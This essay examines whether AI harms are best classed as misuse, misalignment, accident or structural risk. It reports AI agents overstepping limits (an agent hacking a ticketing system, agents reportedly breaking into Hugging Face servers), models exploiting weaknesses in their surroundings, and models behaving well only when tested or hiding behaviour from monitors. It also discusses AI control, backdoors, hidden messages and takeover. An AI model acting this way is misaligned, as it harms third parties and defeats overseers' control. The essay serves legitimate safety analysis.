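Even an imperfect distinction may be worth keeping if it helps people choose precautions. A commenter on Krueger's post draws an analogy to guns, where better safety procedures can stop an actor from mistaking a real gun for a prop, but preventing school shootings takes laws and security. Krueger replies that AI is very unlike guns. Still, developers use different measures against misuse and misalignment.

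Shah and colleagues try to prevent misuse by keeping dangerous capabilities away from people who would abuse them. They test whether a model has such capabilities. If it does, they can train it to refuse harmful requests, watch for suspicious users, limit access to vetted users, and protect the weights from theft.

None of these measures helps much when the user is innocent. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an AI to book cinema tickets, and the AI hacks into the ticketing system to get seats that other people have already taken. The AI had no reason to refuse the request. Shah and colleagues want to address misalignment by improving the judgements used in training, partly by using AI to help people evaluate difficult outputs. In case that fails, they would treat the model as an "untrusted insider", restricting what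 it can access and monitoring what it does.

Tests also provide different evidence about misuse and misalignment. A developer can test its safeguards against misuse by having its own staff try to cause simulated harm with the model, with advantages such as full knowledge of the safeguards. If they fail, outsiders will probably find it difficult too, although a determined attacker may put in more effort. A misaligned model that recognises a test might behave well only because it is being tested. Training a model to avoid a monitor's alarms could also teach it to hide bad behaviour, a problem that doesn't arise when the monitor is used to detect misuse by users.

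Safeguards against misuse and misalignment do overlap. Richard Ngo argues in *Reframing AGI Threat Models* that serious technical work against misuse ends up much the same as work against misalignment. But the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has separate sections and standards for safeguards against malicious users and safeguards against a misaligned model. Both standards require only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, wording that *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong post, criticises as vague.

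The distinction can also affect how fast a developer should move. *The cruel trade off between AI misuse and AI x-risk concerns*, another LessWrong post, considers a company that thinks of itself as responsible and mainly fears misuse. Such a company has a reason to race to build a defensive AGI before somebody dangerous builds a weapon. For people who mainly fear accidents and expect alignment to take a long time to solve, racing is among the worst options. Two companies could therefore agree on how dangerous AI is overall but disagree about whether to race.

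### Obedient systems and the people who control them

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes misuse as involving "harmful human purposes that a system may follow accurately". Much alignment research also tries to make systems obey accurately. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that this creates a trade-off between the risk that a misaligned AGI takes over and the risk that someone in control of an aligned one uses it to subjugate everybody else.

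They refine an argument by the philosopher Simon Friederich, who holds that a completely aligned AGI by definition tries to do whatever its operators want. In *Symbiosis not alignment as the goal for liberal democracies*, Friederich suggests that democracies that allow AGI at all might aim for an "unaligned symbiotic" kind, to prevent a dangerous concentration of power.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that the definition alone does not prove this, because it matters whom the system is aligned with. If its goals reflected the interests of every being that matters morally, it would disregard nobody. Alignment also comes in degrees, so a system might be aligned enough not to seize power but not controllable enough to carry out a long conspiracy. That is only partial protection, since a single harmful act by a very powerful system could be catastrophic.

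They also distinguish static from dynamic alignment. A statically aligned system shares its operators' present goals and keeps those goals even if the operators change theirs. It would not help operators who later decided to become tyrants, but it would become misaligned if their goals changed for good reasons. A dynamically aligned system adopts its operators' new goals, whether good or bad. Whether making a system safer in one respect makes it more dangerous in another therefore depends on the technique.

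Of the techniques Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung assess, the most widely used train a model on feedback. People, or another AI model, rate its answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Developers usually want the model to be helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make a model more useful to everyone, including people planning a poisoning. Training for harmlessness counteracts this, but users can find prompts that exploit conflicts between the three aims, and a little further training can undo it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that the developers of constitutional AI, in which a model supplies the ratings, acknowledged that their method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

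In representation engineering, researchers identify patterns in a model's internal activity associated with a trait such as honesty. They can insert these patterns to make the model more honest, or insert the opposite pattern to make it less so. Because the method requires access to the model's internal activity, the main danger comes from the model's designers, from thieves, and from anyone if the developer publishes the weights.

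Corrigibility means that people can correct a system, including by changing its goals. It addresses Omohundro's worry that advanced systems will protect their goals from modification, but it also allows whoever gains control of the system to give it worse goals.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are more hopeful about robustness, which means keeping a system's behaviour reliable when inputs are unfamiliar or hostile. Robustness would block manipulative prompts without giving anyone a new way to choose the system's goals. But a perfectly robust system would be hard to redirect if its developers had chosen its goals badly. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also see promise in AI control, especially if developers combine it with information about who is using the system and how. AI control aims to limit the damage a system can do even if it is misaligned.

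Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that a superhuman agent with a goal of resisting misuse would usually succeed, but they doubt that developers will reliably build one, because training might instil obedience more thoroughly than resistance and customers don't much want an assistant that refuses their requests. One objection is that today's designers already train models to refuse harmful requests, even from the designers themselves. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that this depends on the designers' good will or on tight control over them, and that a government or a dictator could force the designers to retrain the model.

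They also consider whether ordinary users could cause a catastrophe. Two studies they cite found no significant difference between biological attack plans made with internet access alone and those made with a language model as well. Making a weapon also takes laboratory skills and equipment that most people lack. They reply that an AGI would by definition have the abilities of a very capable group of people, and that robots might eventually do the laboratory work.

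Other objections question whether a misaligned system would seek power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply with arguments about instrumental goals. They also compare the system's arrival to that of aliens who could enslave humanity and whose intentions nobody can predict. People need very specific conditions to flourish, so most goals that such a powerful being might have would be bad for them.

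The trade-off seems most convincing for designers, since a technique for setting a model's goals works for whatever goals they choose. The trade-off is less clear for users, because feedback training produces both the helpfulness a criminal would exploit and the refusals that might stop him. The net effect depends on how reliable those refusals are. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion speculative and note that they examined only a few techniques.

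Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not recommend abandoning alignment, and neither does *Position* (2026), a paper warning that alignment methods could serve censors. Many social measures avoid the trade-off between reducing misalignment and reducing misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect that weaker competition between developers, independent risk assessments before release and clearer liability would reduce one risk without increasing the other. Publishing a model's weights is harder to judge. It lets independent researchers study safety and keeps power from concentrating in a few companies, but also lets anyone remove the model's safeguards.

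## The case that these harms are human acts

Some critics object to the word "misalignment" because they think it relabels human acts. They argue that an AI system does what its makers built it to do and what its users told it to do, so the makers and users are responsible for the harm it causes. Several writers made this argument in the autumn of 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models.

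### "Exactly what it was built to do"

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, criticise a United Nations scientific panel for treating the break-in mainly as a failure of alignment. They argue that the system "did exactly what it was built to do", because a harmful shortcut becomes the logical route when developers give agents a fixed goal, remove the legitimate ways of reaching it and barely enforce any rules. They regard the break-in as a familiar failure of secure design and oversight that happens to involve an agent.

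Tucker and colleagues also object to the panel's wording. The panel writes that "agent activity" made a piece of software fail, which they think moves the blame from the companies to the model. The panel had explained that words such as "cheat" were shorthand and that the behaviour followed from corporate choices, but they think it then forgot this warning and described agents as willingly making sacrifices for their group. They would rather rely on liability, because a company's misconduct is already a reason to act, and nobody has to accept a disputed prediction of catastrophe first.

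Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, are mainly concerned with official investigations. They say a model's outputs are "simply the result of processes and decisions made by humans". An investigator who starts by asking why the model behaved as it did may help the company present the harm as new and unforeseeable. In a report published at Princeton, they use the term "AI model hazards" for conventional failures of operational and technical safeguards, for which a company can be held accountable. The term directs investigators towards the people who set the agents' goals and decided what the agents could access.

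Nguyen and colleagues draw on *AI safety is not a model property*, an older essay in which the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that one usually can't tell whether a model is safe without knowing where and how people use it. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the reader into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The harmful part is the page behind the link, which is never given to the model that writes the email. To avoid ever helping with phishing, a model would have to refuse to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, for instance in email scanners.

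*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that some precautions belong in the surrounding system but says that others make sense in the model. The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor also want models to refuse to produce sexual images of children, which are harmful regardless of what anyone does with them.

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gives only limited support to the claim that misalignment is really human conduct. It is mainly about misuse and lists accidents and reward hacking among failures that are "all different from misuse risks", to which its argument applies less strongly. The phishing example depends on the model lacking a crucial fact, whereas a delivery system whose own records show that patients will go without insulin has the fact it needs. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers should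 morally bear some of the cost of harmful uses, but they call the question of who is responsible for misuse "extremely messy".

### Four claims that need separate arguments

Higgins (2026) puts the view more bluntly in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, arguing that calling the agents "rogue" lets companies avoid responsibility, because AI can't think for itself or act independently and nobody appears to have forbidden the agents to hack. Some of these claims could be true and others false.

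| Claim | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| People caused the harm | Some human decision made a difference to whether the harm happened |
| The system met its stated goal | The system did well by the objective it actually received, in the situation where the harm occurred |
| The system had no intentions | AI systems lack whatever intending requires |
| Only people are answerable | No AI system can bear responsibility, and for each harm some person or organisation does |

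People build these systems and switch them on, so it is hard to deny that they caused the harm. But this proves little, because causing a harm is not enough to make someone responsible for it. A murderer's parents made a difference to whether the murder happened, yet nobody holds them responsible merely because they had a child. The claim is true of both the poisoner who asked a chatbot for a fatal dose and the firm whose system learned to favour large hospitals, so it can't show that the two cases are alike.

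Whether a system met its stated goal is separate from whether it had intentions. A human dispatcher told to minimise delivery costs could deliberately stop deliveries to remote villages and meet the goal perfectly. A satellite navigation device with an out-of-date map has no intentions and still takes the driver to the wrong street.

Whether an AI system has intentions doesn't settle who is responsible for the harm it causes. A falling rock has no intentions, and sometimes nobody is to blame when it hits a house. Philosophers worry about a similar "responsibility gap" for machines. A dog, however, may want to bite the postman, yet only its owner has to answer for the bite. One could therefore believe that AI systems have intentions of some kind and still hold companies fully responsible. Tucker et al. and Nguyen et al. rely heavily on the claim that models have no intentions, but their case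 for corporate accountability doesn't need it.

The phrase "what it was built to do" also blurs the difference between what developers stated and what they wanted. The cleaning robot that broke the vase scored well on its stated goal, but its designers didn't want the vase broken. A fixed goal with no effective rules about how to reach it is a good description of a badly specified goal, which is a common cause of misalignment. So even if Tucker and colleagues are right that the system met its goal, it may not have been aligned with what its developer wanted.

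### Carelessness and the wish to harm

Misuse requires that somebody wanted the harm, which is not part of any of the four claims. The managers in the foreseen shortage caused a death, and they deserve blame for launching a system they knew would cut off the villages. But unlike the poisoner, who wanted to harm the relative, they would have been relieved to hear that the villagers had found insulin elsewhere.

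OpenAI could have told its agents not to access private servers, and Higgins writes that its failure to do so "suggests that it wanted to see if the agents would take that step". The omission is weak evidence of that, because people also leave out an instruction when they didn't think of it, believed it was unnecessary or were in a hurry. Even if a company did want to see whether its agents would hack, it might not have wanted them to damage anyone else's systems. That company might be reckless, which is a serious fault, but it would still differ from one that set out to attack a competitor.

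MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, blame the companies without treating unintended side effects as deliberate misuse. They call the companies' procedures for developing and testing models "dangerously inadequate to prevent foreseeable harm". They also say the key danger comes from the unsolved alignment problem. These two judgements support each other, because a company that can't rely on its system to behave as intended has more reason to contain it properly.

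Blaming a careless company doesn't repair its system. Liability would give the medicine firm a reason to prevent another death, but its engineers would still have to find out what the system had learned and how to change it. Tucker and colleagues could fairly reply that a company with no reliable method for this can leave the system switched off. But that helps less when the company doesn't know it lacks a reliable method, because its system learned a goal that happened to match the right one during testing and so passed every test.

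### Agents that learned the wrong goal

Researchers have produced this kind of failure on purpose. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) describe the best-known example, an agent that ignored a coin. They trained it on CoinRun, a simple video game with computer-generated levels full of enemies and obstacles. The agent's only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers placed the coin at random, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles but generally ran to the end of the level as before.

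Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but acts as if it had a different goal, and so earns little reward. An agent that just gets stuck or wanders about fails in a different way.

They then tested which wrong goal the agent had learned, heading for the wall or simply going right. They made the wall permeable, and all 114 times the agent reached it, the agent went straight through and carried on. A second component of the agent, which estimated how promising each situation was, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. The two components had apparently learned different wrong goals from the same correct reward.

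In another game, the agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key made sense. When the researchers provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them.

A maze experiment is less convincing. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. But nothing in its training had settled whether colour or shape mattered, so it is hard to call either choice wrong.

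*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), a paper from DeepMind, describes an agent that went wrong although nobody had designed it to. Its task was to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a simulated three-dimensional world. It earned reward for each correct visit and lost reward for each mistake. During training it often had a partner that visited the spheres in the right order, and it learned to follow the partner. When the researchers substituted a partner that used a wrong order, the agent followed that one too. It did far worse than an agent moving at random would have done, even though it could observe its own penalties.

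The same paper describes an agent that earned reward for chopping down trees, in a world where trees grew back more slowly as fewer remained. The best long-term strategy was to chop sparingly. But while the agent was still unskilled, getting better at chopping had always increased its reward, and once it became competent it usually cut down the whole forest. It eventually learned to chop sparingly because a few trees always grew back. In a version where they didn't, the forest never recovered.

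Such failures can occur without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model, ten worked examples in which it had to ask for the values of two unknown quantities before doing a sum. When they asked it to work out 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before giving the answer.

The claim "it met its stated goal" is false for the coin, key and sphere experiments. Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralisation, in which a system scores badly on the reward its designers chose, from cases where designers reward the wrong thing and a system can score highly while doing something they dislike. The agent in the coin experiment did what its training had taught it, since the training levels never separated the coin from the right-hand end. But if a defender concludes that it did what it was built to do, then "what it was built to do" means whatever the training produced,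 and no behaviour could count as a failure to do it.

These experiments don't depend on any view about machine minds either. Shah and colleagues attribute a goal to a system when its behaviour fits that goal, whether or not the system represents the goal internally or wants to pursue it. One can agree with Nguyen and colleagues that a model has no intentions of its own and still accept that it may behave as if it had a goal that nobody gave it.

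*How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, an article in Tech Policy Press, traces a change in official definitions of AI. In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, described AI systems as working towards "human-defined objectives". Its 2023 definition refers to "explicit or implicit objectives" and no longer mentions humans. The article treats this as part of a trend towards separating developers from what they build. The newer wording fits the coin agent better, since no human defined the objective of running to the right. But a definition could cover such cases and still mention the people who train the system.

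A harmful output isn't always enough to establish whether a system met its stated goal. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early model for following instructions, to be helpful, truthful and harmless, yet it gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery shop. Shah and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to be informative from innocent questions and then answered a question about theft in the same way. But OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred answers like this one. In that case the model did what its training rewarded, and "it did what it was built to do" would be correct. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing how the raters scored answers to harmful questions, and one of the model's developers guessed that their scores were inconsistent.

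### Experiments since 2022

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to go wrong, so the examples provide little evidence of how often this happens in practice. Later experiments have been more systematic, though they still use simple or artificial settings.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular colour and shape in small mazes. Some agents learned one goal, and others learned two in sequence. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, some with colours or shapes that had never appeared in training, and recorded which object the agent reached first.

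The agents chose fairly consistently, even though nothing in their training told them how to choose. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent. In about 90% of the pairs they had held back for checking, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Agents also remained drawn to features of their first goal after a second round of training unrelated to those features. When an agent's two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of training could change its final preferences considerably.

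In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) first taught a small language model to answer multiple-choice questions in two styles. As "Alice", it answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and as "Bob" it did the reverse. They then rewarded it for correct answers to A questions only. Its accuracy on A questions rose from 40% to 63%, while its accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero, even though the two sets of questions differed only in their labels.

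The researchers had planted the refusals themselves, so this isn't evidence that ordinary training creates them. It does show that rewarding only correct answers can make a model stop giving correct answers elsewhere, even though it still can. In another version, the labels were years. Training on questions labeled 2025 improved the model's answers for that year, but it still did poorly on 2026 and 2027, and further training on 2026 did not help with 2027. A developer who kept retraining such a model on recent tasks would keep getting poor answers on newer ones.

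### Choosing the training method

People who see these harms as human acts have a good reply to the experiments. Developers choose the reward, the examples and the training method, so a goal nobody stated still results from human decisions.

The experiments support this. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin in tests. In another of the DeepMind games, an agent that had trained only on short rounds kept collecting shields after all the monsters were gone, when it should have been collecting apples. Longer training rounds, in which the monsters ran out, solved the problem.

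*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows that the mathematical objective used in training also matters. Developers commonly train an agent to earn the highest average reward across its training worlds. If the coin is somewhere unusual in only a few of those worlds, an agent that ignores it can still come close to the best possible average. Developers can instead minimise the agent's largest expected shortfall in any training world, compared with the best it could have done there, so that doing badly in even one unusual world counts heavily. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training comes close to achieving the first objective, but not when it comes close to achieving the second. In its experiments, existing methods based on the second objective were more reliable, although they didn't always achieve it. Developers still have to include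 the unusual worlds in training.

In *Who Taught the Models to Do That?*, Breunig (2026) makes a similar point about commercial agents. AI companies have spent years making their agents more persistent and better at working together, because an agent that gives up easily disappoints its users. Breunig quotes OpenAI's acknowledgement that persistence can lead a model to find and exploit weaknesses in its surroundings. Companies can also train against such behavior. Anthropic measured whether its models would admit defeat on impossible programming tasks or try to cheat, and changed its training to discourage cheating. According to IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, media reports suggest that OpenAI had been warned that its approach to training could lead to such an incident.

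This reply is a strong argument for holding developers responsible, but it doesn't show that the system met its stated goal or that anyone wanted the harm. A haulage company that chooses not to check its drivers' licences may well be to blame for a crash that follows, even though it didn't choose the crash.

How much blame a developer deserves depends partly on what it could have known. Langosco and colleagues describe their experiments as the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, although people had discussed the idea publicly since at least 2016. A developer today has less excuse for being surprised by it. Brown and Young could predict their agents' preferences fairly accurately from the order and content of their training, at least in simple mazes.

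Knowing that a system might learn a wrong goal is still much easier than knowing which one. Shah and colleagues point out that many things stay the same throughout training, such as the absence of a pandemic, and that developers would have to guess which might matter later. The firm in the learned-goal case could have noticed that its examples left out the villages. It would deserve less blame if the system had relied on a pattern in the records that no careful person would have thought to check.

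## The case for replacing the two-way division

Defenders of the division look for a bad user or a faulty system, and writers concerned with corporate accountability look for a careless company. Other critics think both approaches can miss the main cause, because some harms would probably have happened whoever was in charge. Some of these critics want to add more categories to the existing two, and others want to drop the two altogether.

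### Harm that nobody chose

Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the railways of 1914 as an example. On one prominent account of the First World War, Europe's rail schedules interlocked so tightly that a country had to mobilise its whole army quickly or not at all. Governments that mainly wanted to defend themselves had little time to find out what their neighbours intended. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered. If the account is right, the railways helped to cause the war even though the trains ran as their builders intended and nobody misused them.

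AI could have similar effects, even if it is not used in the fighting. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made submarines and missiles much easier to track, a government that had never wanted a war might fear losing its weapons and use them first in a crisis.

Competition also affects how people build AI. The Uber engineers who switched off the car's emergency brake were under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. More capable engineers might have helped, but they would have worked under the same pressure. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, expected his country to build autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage from the weapons' speed.

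In some situations, changing one person's behaviour would leave the risk much the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare these to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. The remedy then has to change many people's behaviour together. Within a country, legislatures and courts can do this. No authority can do it for all countries, but governments have sometimes done so by treaty, as with the Montreal Protocol.

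*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) adds feedback loops, in which AI and its social surroundings make each other worse. For example, competition might push hospitals to hand decisions to AI, and doctors who had stopped making those decisions would find it harder to take them back.

Some writers treat structure as a third category. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) divides the causes of risk into misuse, misalignment and systemic effects, and says that one can lead to another. But it describes misalignment as occurring "despite good human intentions", which leaves no obvious place for the managers in the foreseen shortage, who were not malicious but hardly had good intentions.

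*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that draws on Zwetsloot and Dafoe, argues that structure is mainly a way of looking at any risk. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, because bad incentives can also contribute to accidents and misuse. One can still ask how much changing incentives would reduce a particular risk.

The post originally said that "accident" described the Uber crash well. A commenter objected that the engineers must have realised they were making the car less safe. The author largely agreed, and now prefers to say that things go wrong because of bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, and often all three. This is probably the most accurate description of the crash, but it would not help a court decide how much blame the engineers deserved.

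Explaining harm by incentives can also make it seem that nobody is to blame. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that AI companies may drift towards failure "not through negligence or malice" but through the kind of organisational dynamics that preceded earlier technological disasters. A company could complete every safety process and still drift, in which case adding more of the same processes may not help. But a company could also use this argument in its own defence.

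### Does "accident" excuse developers?

Krueger thinks the word "accident" gives developers an excuse. In his January 2023 post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, he predicts that developers will release AI systems recklessly unless regulation stops them. He expects this of any technology that can do great harm to third parties. If a disaster follows, calling it an accident will make it sound unpredictable, although the developers should have known better and some of them almost certainly did.

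He doesn't think "misuse" is accurate either, because it suggests a villain who got what he wanted. Hardly anybody wants to destroy the world, but many people are selfish enough to accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit. In the comments he adds that "a known side-effect is not an accident". The foreseen shortage fits his description on a small scale, since the managers knew villagers would lose their medicines and launched anyway.

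Many of the replies are about what "accident" means. John Wentworth associates the word with an obvious danger that nobody dealt with, as in industrial accidents. Olivier Coutu writes that road-safety specialists are abandoning it because it suggests that nobody is at fault, and compares it to the excuse of a child who has carelessly broken a vase. Byrnes answers that the parents would probably tell the child to be more careful, which accepts that it was an accident and still blames the child. He adds that President Carter's commission on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant assigned plenty of blame.

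Shah thinks "structural" is the more forgiving word, since it sounds as if no specific person or organisation did anything wrong. Krueger calls this a good point. He worries that blaming developers may lead people to think developers only need to be more careful, and to overlook the incentives that will keep pushing them to be less careful.

Bensinger thinks the main problem with "accident" is that it sounds minor, like breaking a plate, but opposes replacing it with "recklessness" because that word would draw attention to developers' psychology.

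To find out whether the dispute was only about words, Byrnes asked Krueger if he would still object to "accident" being replaced by a phrase meaning an incident that the people who ran the AGI code did not specifically want. Krueger said he would, partly because the phrase assumes that there is such a thing as "the AGI code", which leaves out many possible disasters. This is the stronger part of his case. Writers can keep the word "accident" from excusing people by saying that an accident may be somebody's fault, but that doesn't help with a disaster that no single project caused.

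### Bob's choice

Grace describes a disaster of that kind in the story of Bob, who buys an AI to save his business even though he suspects that such systems will eventually control everything. She asks whether the result, a universe devoted to keeping 21st-century businesses nominally successful, is misuse, misalignment or an accident, and under her definitions it could be any of the three.

- In misuse, the people involved wanted the bad outcome. Bob chose it knowingly, and liked it better than a long and glorious human future in which his business did less well.
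- In misalignment, the AI wanted the bad outcome and its human creators did not. The strange values that win in the end belong to the AI systems.
- In an accident, the people in power did not want the outcome, but it happened through error. Legislators or the technology's makers may have made a mistake in leaving the decision to Bob.

Grace thinks Bob probably wouldn't hesitate. People running businesses buy petrol vehicles even when they believe that climate change will be a catastrophe in a few hundred years.

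Misuse seems the least convincing of the three labels. Bob wants a thriving business, and presumably he would be just as happy with one if it didn't ruin the future. He also isn't really choosing between the two futures, since other owners would buy the systems even if he refused. He might gladly sign an agreement that stopped every owner from buying. That makes him more like the managers in the foreseen shortage than the poisoner, except that the managers could have saved the patient by themselves.

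A defender of the usual categories could reply that the categories can still guide research when a case belongs to several of them, since either better systems or less selfish owners would have prevented the disaster. This is a good reply for alignment, because systems that did what their owners wanted would hand over their profits instead of spending them on businesses that succeed only in name. It is weaker for misuse, because solving that problem would mean persuading every owner to give up a profit for the sake of people who will live centuries later, which no developer can do by screening its customers.

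### Critch and Russell's decision tree

In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) try to cover every case with a fixed series of questions. They borrow the method from safety engineers, who draw "fault trees" to check that they have considered every way a machine could fail. In their own tree, which covers harm to a whole society, Critch and Russell ask whose actions led to the harm, whether those people formed a unified group, and whether they acted deliberately.

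| Question, in order | Type of risk if the answer is no | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Did a unified group, such as a company, create the technology? | 1. Diffusion of responsibility | Trading programs from many firms interact and crash the stock market |
| Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | 2. Bigger than expected | A chatbot for talking about stress becomes so popular that whole groups of friends leave their jobs on its advice |
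| Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | 3. Worse than expected | An email assistant learns that users accept more of its suggestions when it makes them nervous |
| Did they intend it to harm anyone? | 4. Wilful indifference | A company keeps a profitable system despite its employees' warnings |
| Were they acting for a state? | 5. Criminal weaponisation | Someone converts delivery-drone software to carry explosives |

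If every answer is yes, the harm belongs to a sixth type, state weaponisation. Because each question has only two answers, every societal harm falls into one of the types. Critch and Russell admit that this alone doesn't make the tree useful. Sorting harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover every case, but it would teach us nothing about them.

The stock-market example comes from the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from various companies wiped more than a trillion dollars off US shares within minutes, though people were able to reverse the damage. Critch and Russell also imagine a "production web", in which fully automated companies trade mainly with one another. Each company automates because its competitors do, and everyone benefits for a while. By the time people realise that the companies are using up farmland, drinking water and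 oxygen, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down easily.

Bob's story belongs with the production web if many different companies built the systems. If a single company had built them all, the story's place in the tree would depend only on that company's expectations and intentions, not on Bob's choice. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), which examines 177,000 software tools made for today's AI agents, judges that the agents' structural risks are still mostly theoretical.

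Wilful indifference is the tree's most useful addition to the usual categories. Critch and Russell illustrate it with an invented company, X-corp, which uses automated experiments to find ways of gaining users. The system learns to gain them by causing users to create problems for one another that only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees complain that nobody is checking whether the product benefits its users, but the company keeps putting off changes to a profitable strategy. One employee brings in outside auditors, who can't make sense of the system and find no conclusive evidence of wrongdoing. No regulation requires X-corp to use a system they could understand, and the company continues to grow and harm its users.

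X-corp has only its employees' suspicions, whereas the managers in the foreseen shortage had a clear test result. It also has little reason to investigate, because the answer might cost it money. Critch and Russell therefore want interpretable systems, whose decisions people can understand, partly to give indifferent companies fewer opportunities to "look the other way". They also want regulators to examine such companies continually, as regulators do with makers of food and drugs.

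The four invented cases fit in the tree only if each happens to thousands of people and the medicine firm counts as the creator of its delivery system.

| Case | Place in the tree |
|---|---|
| The poisoner | Unclear, because the person who wanted the harm did not create the chatbot |
| The unforeseen shortage | Type 3, worse than expected |
| The foreseen shortage | Type 4, wilful indifference |
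| The learned goal | Type 3, worse than expected |

The foreseen shortage, which was the hardest case to classify as an accident or misuse, is easy to place in this tree. The poisoner was the easiest case to classify before but is hard to place here, because the tree's questions, read literally, are about what the chatbot's developer expected and intended. If the developer released the chatbot knowing that poisoners posed a substantial risk to society, the deaths count as wilful indifference. Otherwise they are merely worse than expected. Critch and Russell would presumably classify the poisoning as criminal weaponisation, since their discussion of that category includes criminals who adapt other people's software. The tree would then need a rule for when to ask about the user instead of the developer.

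The tree also groups the unforeseen shortage with the learned goal, although one firm stated a bad goal and the other trained its system on unrepresentative examples. This grouping is understandable because the tree is about accountability, but an engineer repairing the system needs to know which of the two happened.

The tree helps match remedies to risks. For impacts that are bigger than expected, Critch and Russell suggest designing systems to behave more cautiously when many copies are running. A bot that sends one person to Central Park for lunch does no harm, but a million copies could send a million people there at once. For impacts that are worse than expected, companies could measure whether people benefit from a product, not just how much they use it. To hinder criminals, developers could scramble a program's code so that nobody can easily remove its safety checks, although the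 most rigorous methods were too inefficient to be practical in 2023.

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) use a simpler tree to classify events that kill all or nearly all of humanity. They ask whether the event resulted from an intention to kill and, if so, whether that intention belonged to a state, an institution, an individual or an AI. The questions in the 2023 tree are only about human creators, so it has no place for an AI that intends to kill.

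The newer tree can also classify Byrnes's example of two countries whose AIs wipe out everyone while trying to win a war. Critch and Tsimerman would call this intentional, because somebody meant to kill some people, even though nobody wanted everyone dead. But their tree no longer separates wilful indifference from honest error, the distinction that matters most for blame. In their unintentional scenario, automated industry gradually displaces farming until people starve, and many accept this as an inevitable side effect of progress. By the same rule, the foreseen and unforeseen shortages would both be unintentional.

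### Misaligned coalitions

Richard Ngo proposes dropping the distinction in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a short talk at a 2024 workshop in Santa Cruz. The transcript is dated 24 October, the day the workshop opened, but the organisers' summary, *Bay Area Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024), lists the talk on the second day, 25 October.

Ngo argues that AI systems are changing from tools into agents. A person misuses an agent by telling it to do something harmful on its own. The agent may then behave much like one that decided to do the same thing without being asked. Ngo claims that the safety work for the two cases also overlaps, and he supports this with pairs of matching tasks.

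| Work against misalignment | Matching work against misuse | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring what AI systems do | Monitoring users and their exchanges with AI systems | Much of the same monitoring infrastructure |
| Detecting a system that behaves well until it switches to a different aim | Detecting a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a system's behaviour | Finding inputs that radically change what the system does |
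| Stopping AI systems from passing one another hidden messages | Stopping jailbreaks, prompts that get round a system's safeguards | Preventing an input from making a system do something bad |
| Stopping an AI from seizing power | Stopping a few people from concentrating power in their own hands | Preventing an illegitimate seizure of power |

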